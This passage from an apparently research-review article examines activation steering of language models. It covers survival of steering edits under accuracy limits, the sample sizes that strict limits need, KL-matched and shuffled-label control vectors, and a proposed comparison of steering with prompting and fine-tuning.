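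The accuracy limit applied to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unedited. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new examples of the behaviour and new questions from the same three tests. An edit passed if its target effect was clearly above zero and it again met the accuracy limit on every test.

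Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations at each limit.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with an edit | Edits that survived | Share of edits | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The study's 109 distinct edits raised the probability of the wanted answer by almost as much on the final test as on the selection data, with averages of 0.124 and 0.125. Accuracy was the main obstacle at the strictest limit, where 23 of the 24 edits kept their target effect but only nine stayed within the limit.

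Raj also tested abilities that were not used to choose the settings. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's school-level word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the limit set for the protected tests. Each GSM8K score covers only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. One possible reason for the larger average loss is that GSM8K requires a written chain of steps, where an early error can spoil later steps, while the protected tests only require choosing an answer.

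Results on open-ended answers were uneven. For each behaviour, a language model scored answers to 24 prompts on a scale from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No edit | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. The scores also leave out some of the worst failures, because Raj excluded the seven of 24 prompts that Llama 3.1 never finished answering when steered to refuse less.

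Raj chose each layer based only on its target effect, so another layer might have given a similar effect with less damage. Raj's study shows how far one kind of edit can go, but it has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline, so it doesn't show whether an operator should prefer that edit to either method.

### How many questions a strict limit needs

Low survival at the 1-point limit may partly reflect the number of test questions, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit does no harm overall but flips 5% of the model's answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Each question then contributes a change of −1, 0 or +1, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.05. With 1,500 questions, the 95% margin on the average change is

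1.96 × √(0.05/1500) = 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. If the measured change is exactly zero, the interval runs from −1.1 to +1.1 points, and this harmless edit fails the 1-point limit.

The edit could still pass if the measured change happened to be slightly positive. The chance of this is about 41% on MMLU and HellaSwag, where Raj's final tests used 1,500 questions each, and 33% on ARC-Challenge, which had 1,172. If the three results are independent, the edit passes all three tests about 6% of the time. Under a 3-point limit, it passes more than 99% of the time.

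Gentler edits flip fewer answers. If a harmless edit flips 2% of answers, it passes all three tests at the 1-point limit about 41% of the time. In Raj's study, 37.5% of edits survived, so chance alone could produce a similar rate. Without the actual flip rates, we can't tell how many of the failed edits did real harm.

More questions would help distinguish the two explanations. If 5% of answers flip, a test needs about 3,900 questions for a harmless edit to have an 80% chance of passing at the 1-point limit. For the same chance of passing all three tests, each test needs about 5,900.

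*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) accepts an edit if measured accuracy on 200 questions stays within 5 points of the unedited model's, without allowing for the margin of error. If 5% of answers flip, that margin is about 3.1 points, so an edit with a true loss well above 5 points could pass.

### Controls for a vector's direction

When a vector changes a model's behaviour, the concept it is named after may not be the cause, because any large enough change to the hidden states may change some answers. Researchers often compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains that this comparison can be unfair because a model is more sensitive to some directions than others. The named vector might change behaviour more than the random ones only because it disrupts the model more.

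They therefore match vectors by disruption. They run the edited and unedited models on unrelated prompts and compare the probabilities of the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability without the edit, q is its probability with the edit, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the edit changes these to 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is about 0.10. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's strength, so if one vector causes four times the divergence of another at the same strength, halving its strength makes their divergences equal. Luo and colleagues adjust every vector until its divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11. If a real vector still changes the target behaviour more than the controls do, greater disruption on the prompts used to measure divergence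 cannot explain the difference.

Raj used this control and two others, with 20 vectors of each kind for each of the 109 edits. The last column shows how many edits had a gain above the 97.5th percentile of their controls. With 20 vectors, that percentile is close to the gain from the best control vector.

| Control | What it shares with the real vector | Average gain | Edits that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
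| Random direction | Length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Random direction, matched by KL | Disruption of unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | Examples, recipe and length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

The real vectors' average gain was 0.124. The controls averaged near zero, but those averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Random vectors are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their effects tend to cancel. The study also steered in both directions, so if any disturbance at all made a model more sycophantic, it would count as a gain when the aim was more sycophancy and as a loss when the aim was less. The last column is better evidence because it compares each edit with its strongest control.

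The shuffled-label control is the hardest to beat. Researchers make it by swapping the positive and negative examples in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, before averaging. This often doesn't destroy the direction. Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the real vector points along (1, 0). Swapping neither pair gives the real direction, swapping both gives its opposite, and swapping only one gives a vector at right angles to it. Half of the possible shuffles therefore produce a vector on the same line as the real one.

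Luo and colleagues measured this overlap for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, using 320 control vectors of each kind. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Only four shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and their cosine similarities with it were between 0.80 and 0.93. A shuffled vector with a larger effect is therefore weak evidence against the real vector, because the two may be nearly the same.

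The same measurements also weaken strong claims for any particular direction, because they show that a vector can beat random directions by pointing only roughly the right way. At equal disruption, random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73%, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 produced 91%.

A vector can also score well for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered the score when the user was right. A test with only mistaken users would not have shown these drops, which suggest that the vector made the model disagree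 with users in general.

### The comparison still missing

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* comes closest to a full comparison of prompts, fixed vectors, linear edits, nonlinear edits, LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it covers only two small models and concepts they had already learned. A stronger test would use the same examples for all six methods, split as in Raj's study, and whoever writes the prompt would work from those examples too. It would repeat the comparison with roughly 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, because the methods differ in how much data they need.

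Each method would also get the same tuning effort. If researchers try 50 combinations of layer and strength for a vector, they should try 50 combinations of learning rate and rank for LoRA and 50 drafts of the prompt. The edits and LoRA should act in the same layers, since many earlier studies compared an edit in one layer with LoRA in all layers. The linear and nonlinear edits should have about the same number of parameters and the same training objective, so that any difference between them comes from nonlinearity.

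The models tested should include several sizes from one family, so that little besides size changes, and at least two large current open-weight models. One of these large models should be a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Raj warns that results from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may not hold for that design.

Full fine-tuning of large models is expensive, so researchers would probably have to test fewer behaviours, but 20 would be too few. If the difference between two methods varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.4 on AxBench's scale, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.18 with 20 behaviours and 0.11 with 50. Both margins are much larger than the 0.017 gap between prompting and full fine-tuning in AxBench.

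The tasks should include four kinds that most studies leave out:

- facts the model cannot know, such as random tables
- skills it lacks, such as predicting a random function
- long tasks in which the right action changes along the way
- abilities that nobody protected while choosing the settings

For the first two, researchers should confirm that the unedited model does no better than chance even with a good prompt. For the last, a separate team could choose the tests after the settings are fixed. In mathematics, researchers should also check whether a small change to the prompt gives the same gain, since Sinii and colleagues recovered much of one vector's benefit by adding a single word.

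### What the results would mean

Researchers should compare how much each method harms fluency and ability when all the methods achieve the same target effect. Otherwise, a weak method can look safe because it does little. If prompts still did the least damage to unprotected abilities, including in large models, the case for prompting would extend well beyond small chat models. If every method did similar damage, the harm would come mainly from the size of the change, and there would be more reason to choose fixed vectors because they take little compute. A nonlinear edit would have to do less damage than an equally well-trained linear one to show that nonlinearity helps. A trained edit would match fine-tuning in a broad sense only if it reached the same accuracy on its own task and preserved the same unprotected abilities.

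How widely an edit works depends on whether the same change to the hidden states stays right throughout a task. If a fixed vector kept a model's tone steady over a hundred turns while a prompt's influence faded, that would support the first position in a setting where researchers have barely tested it. Input-dependent edits should outperform fixed vectors mainly on tasks that require different actions at different steps. If their advantage were just as large on tasks with a constant aim, it might come from their extra parameters or training. The case for weight training would be stronger if its effects persisted across changes of wording, language and task that made both prompts and edits fail. Trained edits should count as equivalent to fine-tuning only if they also succeed and fail on largely the same new questions.

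Tests with random tables and functions would give the clearest results on knowledge and skill. If LoRA and full fine-tuning learned them and every kind of edit failed, developers would have a strong reason to keep using weight training for new material. If a linear edit stored 500 random facts where fixed vectors failed, that would show that a fixed vector is limited mainly because it can't vary with the question, and that overcoming this limit doesn't require nonlinearity. If only a nonlinear edit succeeded, that would support the stronger claim that nonlinearity is needed. A trained edit that learned a random function as well as full fine-tuning, and still worked when the numbers appeared in a new format, would be the best evidence yet that edits can teach a skill.
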